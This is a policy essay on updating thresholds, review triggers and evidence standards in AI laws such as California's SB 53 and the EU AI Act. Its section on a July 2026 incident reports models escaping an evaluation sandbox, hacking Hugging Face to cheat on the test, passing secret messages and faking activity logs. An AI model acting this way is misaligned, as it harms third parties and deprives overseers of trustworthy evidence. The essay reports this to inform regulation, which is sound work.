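A drafter can also replace compute with another test or combine several tests, each of which has different weaknesses. SB 53 already combines compute with revenue, since its heavier duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Test | Can a developer know the answer before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Main errors |
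|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from the planned run | Partly, since many developers do not publish it | Efficient models fall below it, while ordinary models rise above it |
| Annual revenue | Yes, from last year's accounts | Easily for listed companies, less so for private ones | Well-funded start-ups escape, and large firms new to AI may qualify |
| Tested ability | No, only during or after training | Only with access to the model | Weak testing hides abilities, and tests become too easy |

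A capability test measures the danger most directly, but it is also the easiest to get wrong without noticing, because a model can fail when the tester has not tried hard enough to bring out the ability. A duty that starts only once a test has found a dangerous ability also comes too late to require precautions during the training that produced it.

The most thorough advice to California on this choice came from a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened in 2024. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advised that compute, if legislators use it at all, works best as an easy first filter to find developers who deserve a closer look. It cautioned against general tests of company size, pointing to the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with influential models. It also recommended letting officials replace the measure itself as well as change its value. California's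 legislators kept compute and added the revenue test anyway, to spare smaller start-ups. The revenue test is defensible as a way to spare companies that can't afford the paperwork, but it doesn't measure how dangerous their models are.

A badly chosen compute threshold would do less damage if exceeding it only required a model to undergo capability tests, and the test results determined whether the full set of duties applied. The threshold could then be low, since models above it would not automatically face those duties. Someone would still have to decide which tests count and what result triggers the duties, so the main thing to keep up to date would be a set of tests instead of one number, and the tests would probably need revision more often.

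### California gives up its delegated power

California has considered three arrangements for keeping its definitions current. The first was in SB 1047, the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and it would have created a Board of Frontier Models inside the state's Government Operations Agency. According to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*, the agency would have had to issue regulations updating the definition of a covered model by January 1, 2027, and annually after that. The agency could have changed the compute threshold, but the $100 million minimum was set in the statute, so only the legislature could have extended the law to models that cost less to train.

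Newsom argued in his veto message that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, and called adaptability critical. SB 53, which followed in 2025, also used a delegated power at first. Under the July draft, the 10^26 threshold would have applied until the end of 2026. From 2027 the Attorney General could have replaced it with a new definition by regulation, and without such a regulation the old threshold would have stayed in force (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

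Under that power, the Attorney General could cover only "well-resourced large developers at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If the Attorney General concluded that smaller developers, or developers well behind the frontier, could cause a catastrophe, the office would have had to send the legislature a proposal and wait for a new statute.

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce still objected. It accepted that the law needed to adapt, but did not want an official without technical expertise to decide whom the law covered, and called the authority "unfettered". It also pointed out that the draft allowed yearly updates to the definition but did not require them, so an Attorney General might consider one only every five years. The coalition suggested that an annual review by a legislative committee might give more assurance. It also complained that the draft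 tied updates to developers' size and so left out evidence about dangerous models from small companies.

This criticism was partly fair, since an Attorney General's office consists mainly of lawyers and the power was optional. But "unfettered" was an exaggeration, given the limits on whom the regulation could reach and the factors the Attorney General had to consider. The sponsors defended the power by citing the working group's advice on adapting thresholds over time.

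Legislators had removed the power by September. In its analysis of the final text, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed it among the provisions cut or narrowed to meet opponents' concerns. In the same period, legislators removed the independent audits planned for 2030 and whistleblower protection for contractors, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Under the July draft, companies' assessments of the risks from internal use of their models would have been public, but they now go to the state's emergency office as confidential summaries.

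In place of the Attorney General's power, the enacted law has a yearly recommendation from the Department of Technology, the agency that oversees the state's own computer projects. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* reproduces the procedure. The department must assess recent evidence, recommend whether and how to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", and send the legislature a report. It has to take five things into account:

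- thresholds in international standards and federal rules, with a duty to align with a federal definition where that fits the law's purposes;
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will apply to them;
- how simple it is to work out who is covered;
- whether someone other than the developer can verify the answer.

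The last three favour compute and revenue over tested ability, for the reasons in the table above. None of the five mentions how dangerous a model is, so the department can take that into account only through its general duty to consider evidence relevant to the law's purposes.

The text also supports one side of the disagreement about what the threshold is for. It directs the department to define "frontier model" so that the term applies to models at the frontier, which suggests a higher threshold as training runs grow. The law firm Orrick reads it in roughly this way in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which presents the yearly review as a response to "scope creep", meaning that more and more developers cross a fixed line. The committee's September analysis gives the opposite example, that a model capable of causing catastrophe may come to need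 less compute, and adds that the department may recommend criteria based on what models can do. A department that wanted to propose a lower threshold could cite its duty to reflect technological developments, but the more specific wording would support its opponents.

The first report is due by January 1, 2027. The California Department of Technology accepted written comments on the three definitions until June 1, 2026. The state's register of agency reports, *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists a deadline for every year through 2039, and in August 2026 it showed no report filed.

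Even if the department reports on time and the legislature agrees, a bill passed in 2027 would not change the threshold until January 2028, because California statutes normally take effect on the January 1 after the governor signs them. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, it would drop by another two-thirds between the report and the new rule. An Attorney General's regulation would have been quicker, but perhaps by only a few months, because California also requires public comment and legal review for regulations. More importantly, an official with delegated power can act even when legislators are busy or divided.

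California's executive branch now wants the state to have far more discretion than the July draft would have given the Attorney General. In November 2026, after a series of attacks by AI agents on outside computer systems, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations from a group of experts and the Government Operations Agency. Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline safety standards, order emergency shutdowns, and cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that legislators could introduce bills from December 7 and that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on shutdown authority and incident reporting.

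All of this needs a statute first. An official who can cap a kind of research, unlike one who can only adjust a number, decides what companies may do at all. The coalition's complaint about unchecked discretion was overstated in 2025, but it would be stronger against this power unless the legislature specified when and on what grounds an official could use it.

When legislators passed New York's RAISE Act in June 2025, it had no update procedure comparable to California's review. The amended law lets the new supervising office make regulations to carry out the act and, from 2028, requires it to recommend changes. But the compute and revenue thresholds are in the statute itself, and a general power to carry out a statute does not let an agency contradict a number written in it. The office can probably decide what a report must contain, but it cannot lower the compute threshold so that a model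 trained with 10^25 operations counts as a frontier model.

SB 53 grants one power to make regulations. California's emergency office may use it to designate federal laws or guidance as a substitute for the state's incident reporting rules, provided they are at least as strict.

### The European Commission's delegated acts

The EU AI Act gives the Commission the kind of power that California removed from SB 53. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, is presumed to have the high-impact abilities that trigger the systemic-risk duties. The Commission can change that threshold through a *delegated act*, a binding rule adopted under authority from a statute. Article 51(3) requires it to do so when necessary to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes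 more efficient.

Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act, and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit. Each has three months to object and can extend the period by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes law. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, which is 361 of 720, so absences and abstentions favour the Commission. The Council needs a qualified majority. Either institution can also withdraw the Commission's power. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless either institution opposes the extension.

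The California department's proposal takes effect only if legislators act on it, whereas the European Commission's takes effect unless legislators block it. The Commission can therefore correct a rule without waiting for time on the legislative calendar, but it can also weaken one this way. If it raised the threshold to 10^27 under industry pressure, opponents would have three to six months to assemble 361 votes on a technical issue that few voters had heard of.

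The EU number also matters less than the American one, because officials can correct a mistake about a single model without changing the rule for everybody. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that the Commission can weigh other criteria, including a model's size, its results on capability tests, and whether at least 10,000 registered business users have access to it. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to a dangerous model below the threshold, and the Commission can then designate that model individually. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. In California, a dangerous model just below 10^26 operations stays outside the law until the legislature acts.

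### The Montreal Protocol's adjustments

Delegated updating has a longer record in ozone protection. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Treaties normally change through amendments, which bind only the countries that ratify them, and ratification can take years. Article 2(9) of the Protocol adds a faster procedure, called an *adjustment*, for changing the timetable on which countries must cut chemicals the treaty already controls.

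A country proposes the adjustment at least six months before a meeting of the parties. The parties try to reach consensus, and if they fail, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries present and voting. The adjustment then binds every party without ratification, including those that voted against it, normally six months after formal notice.

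The parties soon used this procedure. The 1987 text required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. In 1990, with stronger evidence that these chemicals were causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, the parties adjusted the target to a complete phase-out by 2000. In 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996.

Adding a new group of chemicals still takes an amendment. The parties agreed in Kigali in 2016 to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate, and the United States did not ratify that amendment until 2022. Under the treaty, governments agreed in advance to faster or slower cuts in chemicals they had already agreed to control, but kept the right to refuse controls on new ones.

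A drafter of AI rules can copy this separation, but should not expect the same results. The parties adjusted limits on identifiable chemicals. Governments could count the tonnes, and scientists could estimate how each tonne affected the ozone layer. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how an extra 10^25 operations changes the risk of a catastrophe. Substitutes for CFCs also became available, so some large producers had less reason to resist a faster timetable. AI developers have no substitute for their most capable models.

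| Design | Who decides | What they may change | How others can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as enacted | The legislature, on yearly advice | Anything | Either chamber can decline to pass the bill, or the governor can veto it |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | The Attorney General | The definition of a large developer, within limits | A new statute or a lawsuit |
| SB 1047 | The Government Operations Agency, yearly | The compute threshold, but not the cost floor | A new statute or a lawsuit |
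| EU AI Act | The Commission | The threshold and related criteria | An objection from Parliament or the Council, or a lawsuit |
| Montreal Protocol | A two-thirds vote of the parties, with the two group majorities | Timetables for listed chemicals | Enough votes against it |

### What a legislature may legally hand over

Constitutions limit how much of this work a legislature can delegate. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the Commission to change only the "non-essential elements" of a law, and the law must define the aim, content, scope and duration of the power. In *Parliament v Council*, a 2012 case about patrols at sea borders, the Court of Justice treated rules as essential if they require political choices, and found that serious interference with fundamental rights can require the legislature's involvement. Moving the AI Act's threshold from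 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 looks non-essential, especially since the Act expressly provides for such changes. A threshold so high that no model qualified would be easier to challenge, because it would cancel duties that the legislators had chosen to impose. No court has ruled on where the line between these cases falls.

In the United States, Congress may delegate rulemaking power to an agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute for breaking that rule since 1935, and in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) it again upheld a broad delegation, over fees that fund telephone and internet service. The greater risk today is that a court will read an agency's power narrowly. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required agencies to have clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political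 significance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but accepted that Congress can expressly authorise an agency to define a term.

These cases favour narrow, explicit wording. A clause that lets a department change the compute figure in a named section, for stated reasons, should be fairly safe from legal challenge. A general power to issue whatever rules are needed for AI safety is likely to be challenged in court as soon as the department uses it to issue a costly rule.

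Congress also cannot copy the European right of objection. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one chamber alone cannot cancel an executive decision, because doing so is lawmaking, which requires a vote of both chambers and presentation to the president. Congress can overturn a recent regulation by a fast-track resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, and presidents seldom want to cancel their own agencies' work. In practice, a federal agency with power over a threshold would face less legislative control than the Commission does.

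State courts apply their own tests. California's Supreme Court held in *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968) that the legislature must settle the fundamental policy questions itself and provide safeguards against abuse. The Attorney General's power in the July draft would probably have met that test, but an unrestricted power to cap AI research might not. New York's highest court was stricter in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), where it struck down a health agency's limits on indoor smoking. The agency had weighed public health against business interests on its own, after legislators had repeatedly failed to agree. New York's AI office would run a similar risk if it used its general power to revive something like the deployment ban that legislators dropped.

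### How far to let an official move the number

The case for delegation depends on how fast the facts change and how often the legislature is likely to revisit the subject. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls threefold each year, a threshold that the legislature updates every four years would be 81 times too high by the end of each period. Developers of harmless models above the threshold would also remain bound by the rules until the legislature acted.

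But if a department can change the threshold, an industry that wants it raised has to persuade only that department instead of two chambers and a governor. Keeping the number in the statute doesn't guarantee that it will change only because of evidence, though, since a legislature can raise it without giving any reason, whereas an American agency normally has to answer the main objections before it changes a rule.

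A compromise is to let an agency change the threshold only within a range. A statute could set the threshold at 10^26 operations, let an expert agency move it anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27, and say whether it should track dangerous abilities or the frontier. An agency under industry influence could then raise the threshold tenfold at most. Legislators could also let the agency move it in only one direction.

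The technology can move outside the range. If the agency keeps lowering the threshold as dangerous abilities require less compute, it will reach the lower limit after about two years at the threefold rate, or anywhere from 17 months to nearly four years across the spread of Ho and colleagues' estimates. A wider range would last longer but would also let a hostile official do more harm, so its width should depend on how soon the legislature is likely to revisit the law.

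## Deciding what evidence opens a review, and who weighs it

An agency that may move a compute threshold anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27 operations can also leave it untouched for ten years. Officials have other work and can easily put off a review that will annoy an industry or a minister. To prevent this, a drafter can write a *trigger* into the rule, meaning a date, an event or a measurement that obliges someone to open a review or apply a stricter duty. A review takes a few officials some months, so fairly weak evidence can justify opening one, but imposing a new duty on companies needs stronger evidence.

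### Dates, incidents and test results

Article 112 of the EU AI Act schedules reviews by date. Every year the Commission must consider whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it must report on whether the high-risk list needs new categories, whether more systems need transparency duties, and how well supervision works. By 2 August 2029, and every four years after that, it must evaluate the whole Act and propose amendments if necessary.

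If the date is fixed in advance, a review can start without anyone having to agree that something has gone wrong. But full evaluations are four years apart, and if training runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year, the largest will grow by a factor of 256 to 625 between one evaluation and the next. A timetable also doesn't prevent a government from reopening the rule early. The Commission proposed its Digital Omnibus more than three and a half years before the first full evaluation was due, and the new ban on sexual images came in through that package, not through the yearly review of banned practices.

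An event trigger, such as a serious incident, can start a review much sooner, but it may depend on somebody getting hurt. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) recalls that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it in 1986, and that this record led engineers to neglect warnings. A review that waited for an accident would not have begun during any of those missions.

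Aviation deals with this by collecting reports of near misses. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. Without such protection, a duty to report gives companies a reason not to look hard for incidents.

The third kind of trigger is a measured capability, where a duty applies if a model can do a specific thing. For example, if a model can break into a well-defended network without human help, its developer must improve its own security before continuing. In August 2026 OpenAI applied such a trigger from its own framework. It said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the critical level for cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work until it had stronger controls. "Cannot rule out" is a much lower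 bar than proof that the model has the ability, and it accounts for the possibility that tests miss an ability.

Another problem with capability triggers is that they depend on tests, and a test of a dangerous ability can itself cause harm, as became obvious in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident and the gap in SB 53

During an internal evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on the evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Mission Local, citing an investigation by the AI research non-profit METR, reports that the agents also left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. A regulator who used test scores and logs to decide whether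 a duty applied would have been relying on evidence that the models had tried to corrupt.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, told KQED that this was the first very big case of a highly capable model breaking out in a way that harmed a third party. California's law did not require OpenAI to report it. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It recognises four kinds of incident:

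- access to a model's weights, or theft of or tampering with them, without authorisation and with death or injury as a result;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

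The attack injured nobody and fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe. The faked logs arguably bring it close to the fourth category, but the state said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

Legislators had created part of this gap deliberately. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists a late amendment to SB 53 that limited certain categories of incident to those that result in harm. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. If loss of control was one of the narrowed categories, the earlier text would probably have covered the incident.

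State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered it. He has a stake in saying so, but the claim is plausible. Under SB 1047, an incident only had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, for example because a model acted autonomously in ways no user had requested.

On August 21 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. It defined such incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise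 that party's confidential information. This definition closely fits the July attack but would miss other cases, such as a model that sabotaged its own developer's safety research. Monitoring would inform the state only if developers also had to report what they found.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 11–13, 2026 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 20, 2026 | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |
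| August 21, 2026 | OpenAI asks for changes to SB 53 |
| August 31, 2026 | California's legislative session ends |
| December 7, 2026 | Legislators can introduce new bills |
| January 1, 2028 | An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect |

The request came 39 days after the attack ended and ten days before the end of the session. That left legislators about a week to act, because California requires a bill's final text to be public for 72 hours before the vote. They passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on the last day, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, but SB 53 appears not to have been amended during the session. A bill with two-thirds support in each chamber could take effect as soon as the governor signed it, perhaps in spring 2027. An ordinary bill would leave the gap in place until nearly eighteen months after the attack.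 The yearly review of SB 53's definitions need not address the gap either, because it concerns which models and developers the law covers, not which incidents they must report.

A broader reporting duty would probably have changed little in this case. If SB 53 had covered near misses, OpenAI's report would have been due on August 4, and by then both Hugging Face and OpenAI had publicly disclosed the incident. Such a duty matters more when no outside victim notices. The agents first gained unauthorised internet access sometime between June and July, so a developer monitoring its tests closely might have had to file a report before the attack. According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests going back to April.

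A trigger for a review would have saved far more time, provided that the reviewer could act on the result. Suppose SB 53 had required the state's emergency office to finish a review within 60 days of a model escaping a test, and had let it widen the list of reportable incidents by temporary regulation. Under California's emergency procedure, a regulation can take effect after about ten days of legal review and normally lasts six months. If the 60 days had started on July 20, the wider reporting duty could have applied by the end of September 2026, fifteen months before an ordinary statute. If the office had overreacted, its rule would have lapsed unless the office defended it in the slower public procedure.

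### Where the evidence comes from

Once a review is open, somebody has to supply the facts, and the developers hold most of them.

| Source | Who produces it | What a reviewer can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | The developer, sometimes a victim | How models fail in practice | The developer must notice the incident, and the definition must cover it |
| Published frameworks | The developer | Which precautions it has promised | A promise is not evidence of compliance |
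| Audits | An outside firm | Whether the developer keeps its promises | The developer usually pays the auditor |
| Government testing | A public institute | What a model can do, sometimes before release | In the United States, access depends on the developer's consent |
| Scientific panels | Outside experts | What all the evidence means when taken together | Politicians or officials choose the experts |

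SB 53 relies mostly on the first two. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California moved towards independent checks in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed two laws that set up a framework for outside audits and a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

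Companies also decide which failures outsiders can study. Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. The researchers add that lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers because a court might later read the records, so some of the evidence will never exist unless companies have a duty to document risks.

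A reviewer can use a company's evidence but should give it less weight than independent evidence. Suppose a regulator thinks a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe. The developer's studies rate 95 percent of safe models as safe, but also 60 percent of unsafe ones, because the developer chooses the tests. Out of 100 safe and 100 unsafe models, 95 safe ones and 60 unsafe ones would receive a favourable study. After reading one, the regulator should therefore put the chance that the model is safe at 95 out of 155, or 61 percent. If an independent auditor cleared the same share of safe models but only 10 percent of unsafe ones, a favourable finding from that auditor would raise the chance to 90 percent.

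An unfavourable study from the same developer is far more informative. Only 5 of the safe models and 40 of the unsafe ones would receive one, so the chance that a model with such a study is safe falls to 11 percent. A company's admission against its own interest therefore deserves more weight than its reassurances.

Extra studies may add less than they appear to. The regulator would need seven favourable company studies to raise its belief above 95 percent, and only if their errors were independent would seven be enough. If all seven used the same flawed method, the last six would add nothing. The problem is worse if the developer runs three studies and publishes only the most favourable one. About 94 percent of unsafe models would then get a favourable published study, which should raise the regulator's belief from 50 to only 52 percent. A rule can prevent this by requiring developers to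 register each test before running it and to report every result.

OpenAI's request to California is harder to discount, because it is unclear whether the request serves the company's interest. OpenAI asked for duties that would cost it money, and said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such costs could create a "moat" around established developers, since smaller rivals would struggle to pay them. He also thought the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had warned in 2025 that early-stage companies often cannot absorb compliance costs. For now, the $500 million revenue test shields most start-ups from SB 53's heavier duties, so the disadvantage to smaller rivals would become a serious concern mainly if legislators extended those duties to them.

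Outside experts can have interests too. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve others, discloses where contributors went after finishing their work on it. One now works at California's emergency office, one at Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers at OpenAI. These moves don't discredit the report, and disclosing them is good practice. Because few people understand frontier models well, a regulator that excluded everyone with a past or future link to the industry might have no experts left to consult.

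### How much proof to require

Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that respond too early may entrench policies that do not work, but waiting may leave society unprotected when a serious risk arrives. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later rules, and Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the law similarly.

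Several people have argued for a high standard of proof. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that California's approach must rest on empirical evidence and science. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, arguing that the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI can't be meaningfully estimated because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate.

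Casper and colleagues reply that a high bar for evidence favours inaction, especially on harms that are diffuse or have never happened, because these are harder to measure. Companies subject to the rules also fund or carry out much of the research, so the available evidence may understate the danger. They compare calls for more evidence with earlier campaigns over tobacco, acid rain and climate change, in which industries used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. The comparison is a reason to question motives, but it doesn't show that today's sceptics are wrong. People can ask for better evidence in good faith, and Casper and colleagues caution against treating everyone who does so as a single group.

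Their more useful argument separates two kinds of rule. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with their systems, such as a ban on releasing certain models. *Process* rules govern how developers work, such as requirements to register models, assess risks or report incidents. They think a lack of evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, and judged in February 2025 that the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute. The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) makes the same case for requiring developers to report, and argues that this would be worthwhile even if current safety tests were worthless.

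The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Casper and colleagues criticise a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, partly because it did not disclose that five of them had industry ties. But the article demanded a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal policy". Bommasani was later a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommends rules that generate evidence and accepts modelling, simulation and adversarial tests, as well as past harm, as grounds for policy. Most of the remaining disagreement is about which duties are committal enough to need strong evidence.

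Suppose a danger, if real, would cause $1 billion of harm a year, and either of two duties would prevent it. A reporting duty that costs $20 million a year is worth having if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 2 percent. A licensing duty that costs $500 million a year in delayed products is worth having only if that chance exceeds 50 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that nobody knows the true probability, but it still makes little sense to demand the same proof for both duties, and opening a review should require less proof than either.

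The strongest reply to Casper and colleagues is that mistakes can become permanent. *The California Report* points to the early internet, where initial design choices shaped what was possible for decades. Process rules can also contain such mistakes. SB 53's incident definition belongs to a reporting rule, a supposedly low-risk kind of rule, yet legislators wrote it so that it left out the most important incident of its first year. Casper and colleagues also call the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", but that is hard to apply to the monitoring duty OpenAI proposed, given what the company said about its own costs. Process rules therefore need triggers for review too, though an error in one will usually do less harm than a mistaken ban.

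### A limit that moves with the regulator's own knowledge

If a reporting duty is badly defined, officials may also take an absence of reports as evidence of safety. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) model a version of this problem. A developer decides how far to push a technology that may turn out to be beneficial or harmful. It learns privately as it goes, and development cannot be undone. At any given level of confidence, the developer wants to go at least as far as the regulator would. The regulator does not know what the developer will learn or how fast, so it looks for the policy with the best worst-case result.

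With no regulation, or with a tax that rises steadily with development, the worst case is often one in which the only possible news is bad. As long as no disaster happens, the developer grows more confident and carries on. Suppose everyone starts out 50 percent confident that the technology is safe, and a harmful technology has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster at each stage. After five stages without a disaster, they should be 75 percent confident, but if the technology is harmful, the sixth stage is as dangerous as the first. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator's losses in such cases can grow without limit.

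The best policy in their model is a fixed fee plus a hard limit on development. The developer may continue or stop as it likes below the limit, so it can respond to what it learns, but it may not go past it. In the basic version, where the regulator learns nothing, the limit is the development level *l* that maximises

[U(μ₀, l) − U(μ₀, 0)] + V(μ₀, l)

where μ₀ is the initial belief that the technology is safe, U is the developer's expected benefit and V is the regulator's.

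Their third theorem covers a regulator who also learns. The limit should then loosen as the regulator becomes more confident of safety and tighten as the regulator becomes more worried. But it should respond only to the regulator's own belief, even though the developer knows more. Offering the developer a menu of options to draw out its private knowledge would not improve the worst-case result, because a developer with good evidence and one with only optimism would both ask for a higher limit.

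This is a strong argument for government testing, but the model takes the way the regulator learns as given. It therefore leaves out the main problem in this field, which is that people lobby regulators and supply them with slanted studies. If a real agency learns mainly from companies, its limit will move with their views after all. The policy is also deliberately cautious and will sometimes stop development that both sides would have wanted to continue, and its hard limit is far more demanding than the disclosure duties in SB 53. A drafter can still borrow the idea for smaller decisions by requiring an agency to base any change to a threshold on evidence it has produced or verified itself.

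### The air-quality committee

American air-quality law has combined a fixed review schedule with an outside scientific panel since 1977. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits for six common pollutants every five years. A committee of seven outside members reviews the science and recommends changes. It includes a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and a representative of state air agencies. The head of the EPA makes the decision but must explain any important departure from the committee's advice. The limits must protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) that the agency may not consider the cost of compliance when it sets them.

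The EPA has often missed the five-year review date. It left its 1978 limit for lead unchanged until 2008, when it cut the limit by 90 percent after a court imposed a deadline. The law lets citizens sue over a missed review, and without that right the delay might have been longer.

The duty to explain has also made a difference. In 2006 the EPA kept its annual limit for fine particles, a form of soot, at 15 micrograms per cubic metre, although the committee had recommended 13 to 14. A federal appeals court sent the decision back in 2009 because the agency had not adequately explained why 15 was safe enough. The agency lowered the limit to 12 in 2012.

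The committee's membership was easier to attack than its procedure. In 2017 the EPA barred scientists who held its research grants from serving on its advisory committees, but set no such bar for people with industry funding. Courts later rejected the policy. In 2018 the agency disbanded the larger panel of specialists that was helping the committee with fine particles, and the committee asked for that expertise back. The committee's members could not agree whether the limit needed to change, and in 2020 the EPA kept it at 12. Members of the disbanded panel had met on their own and recommended 8 to 10.

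The Biden administration then dismissed the whole committee in 2021 and appointed a new one. Its members agreed that 12 was too high, and the EPA lowered the limit to 9 in 2024. The second Trump administration dismissed that committee in January 2025, and in November the agency asked a court to strike down the new limit. Some new research appeared between the 2020 and 2024 decisions, so the lower limit was not due only to new appointments. But when each administration picks its own scientists, outsiders have trouble telling how much of a change comes from new research and how much from new appointments.

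An AI panel would start with less independent evidence. Public monitors measure soot, and researchers have studied its effects on large populations for decades, while AI developers control access to their models and most of the data about them. The EU AI Act requires the experts on its scientific panel to be independent of AI providers, but lets the Commission choose them.

To make such a panel harder to remake, a drafter could give members fixed, staggered terms, allow dismissal only for misconduct, and let outside scientific bodies nominate some of them. If terms last six years and a third of the seats change every two years, a hostile government would need about four years to replace a majority. The same delay would apply to replacing a majority that was wrong, so the panel should publish its dissents, and the agency should be free to reject its advice if it gives reasons that a court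 can review.

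## Making a rule harder to loosen than to tighten

A good advisory panel and a duty to give reasons make a bad decision easier to spot, but an agency willing to face criticism can still loosen the rule. Under an *anti-backsliding clause*, an authority can keep or tighten a standard but can loosen it only under conditions set in advance, or not at all. Congress wrote such clauses into American energy and water law in 1987, and the EU AI Act has several.

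### The conditions in the AI Act

The AI Act lists its sensitive high-risk uses in Annex III. Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task. The Commission can change both the list and the exemptions by delegated act, but what it has to show depends on the change.

| Change | Article | Usual effect | What the Commission must show |
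|---|---|---|---|
| Add a use to the list | 7(1) | Tightens | The use is in a field that Annex III already covers, and is at least as risky as the uses on the list |
| Remove a use from the list | 7(3) | Loosens | The systems no longer pose any significant risk, and overall protection under EU law does not fall |
| Add or modify an exemption | 6(6) and 6(8) | Loosens | Concrete and reliable evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk, and no fall in overall protection under the Act |
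| Delete an exemption | 6(7) and 6(8) | Tightens | Concrete and reliable evidence that protection would otherwise fall |

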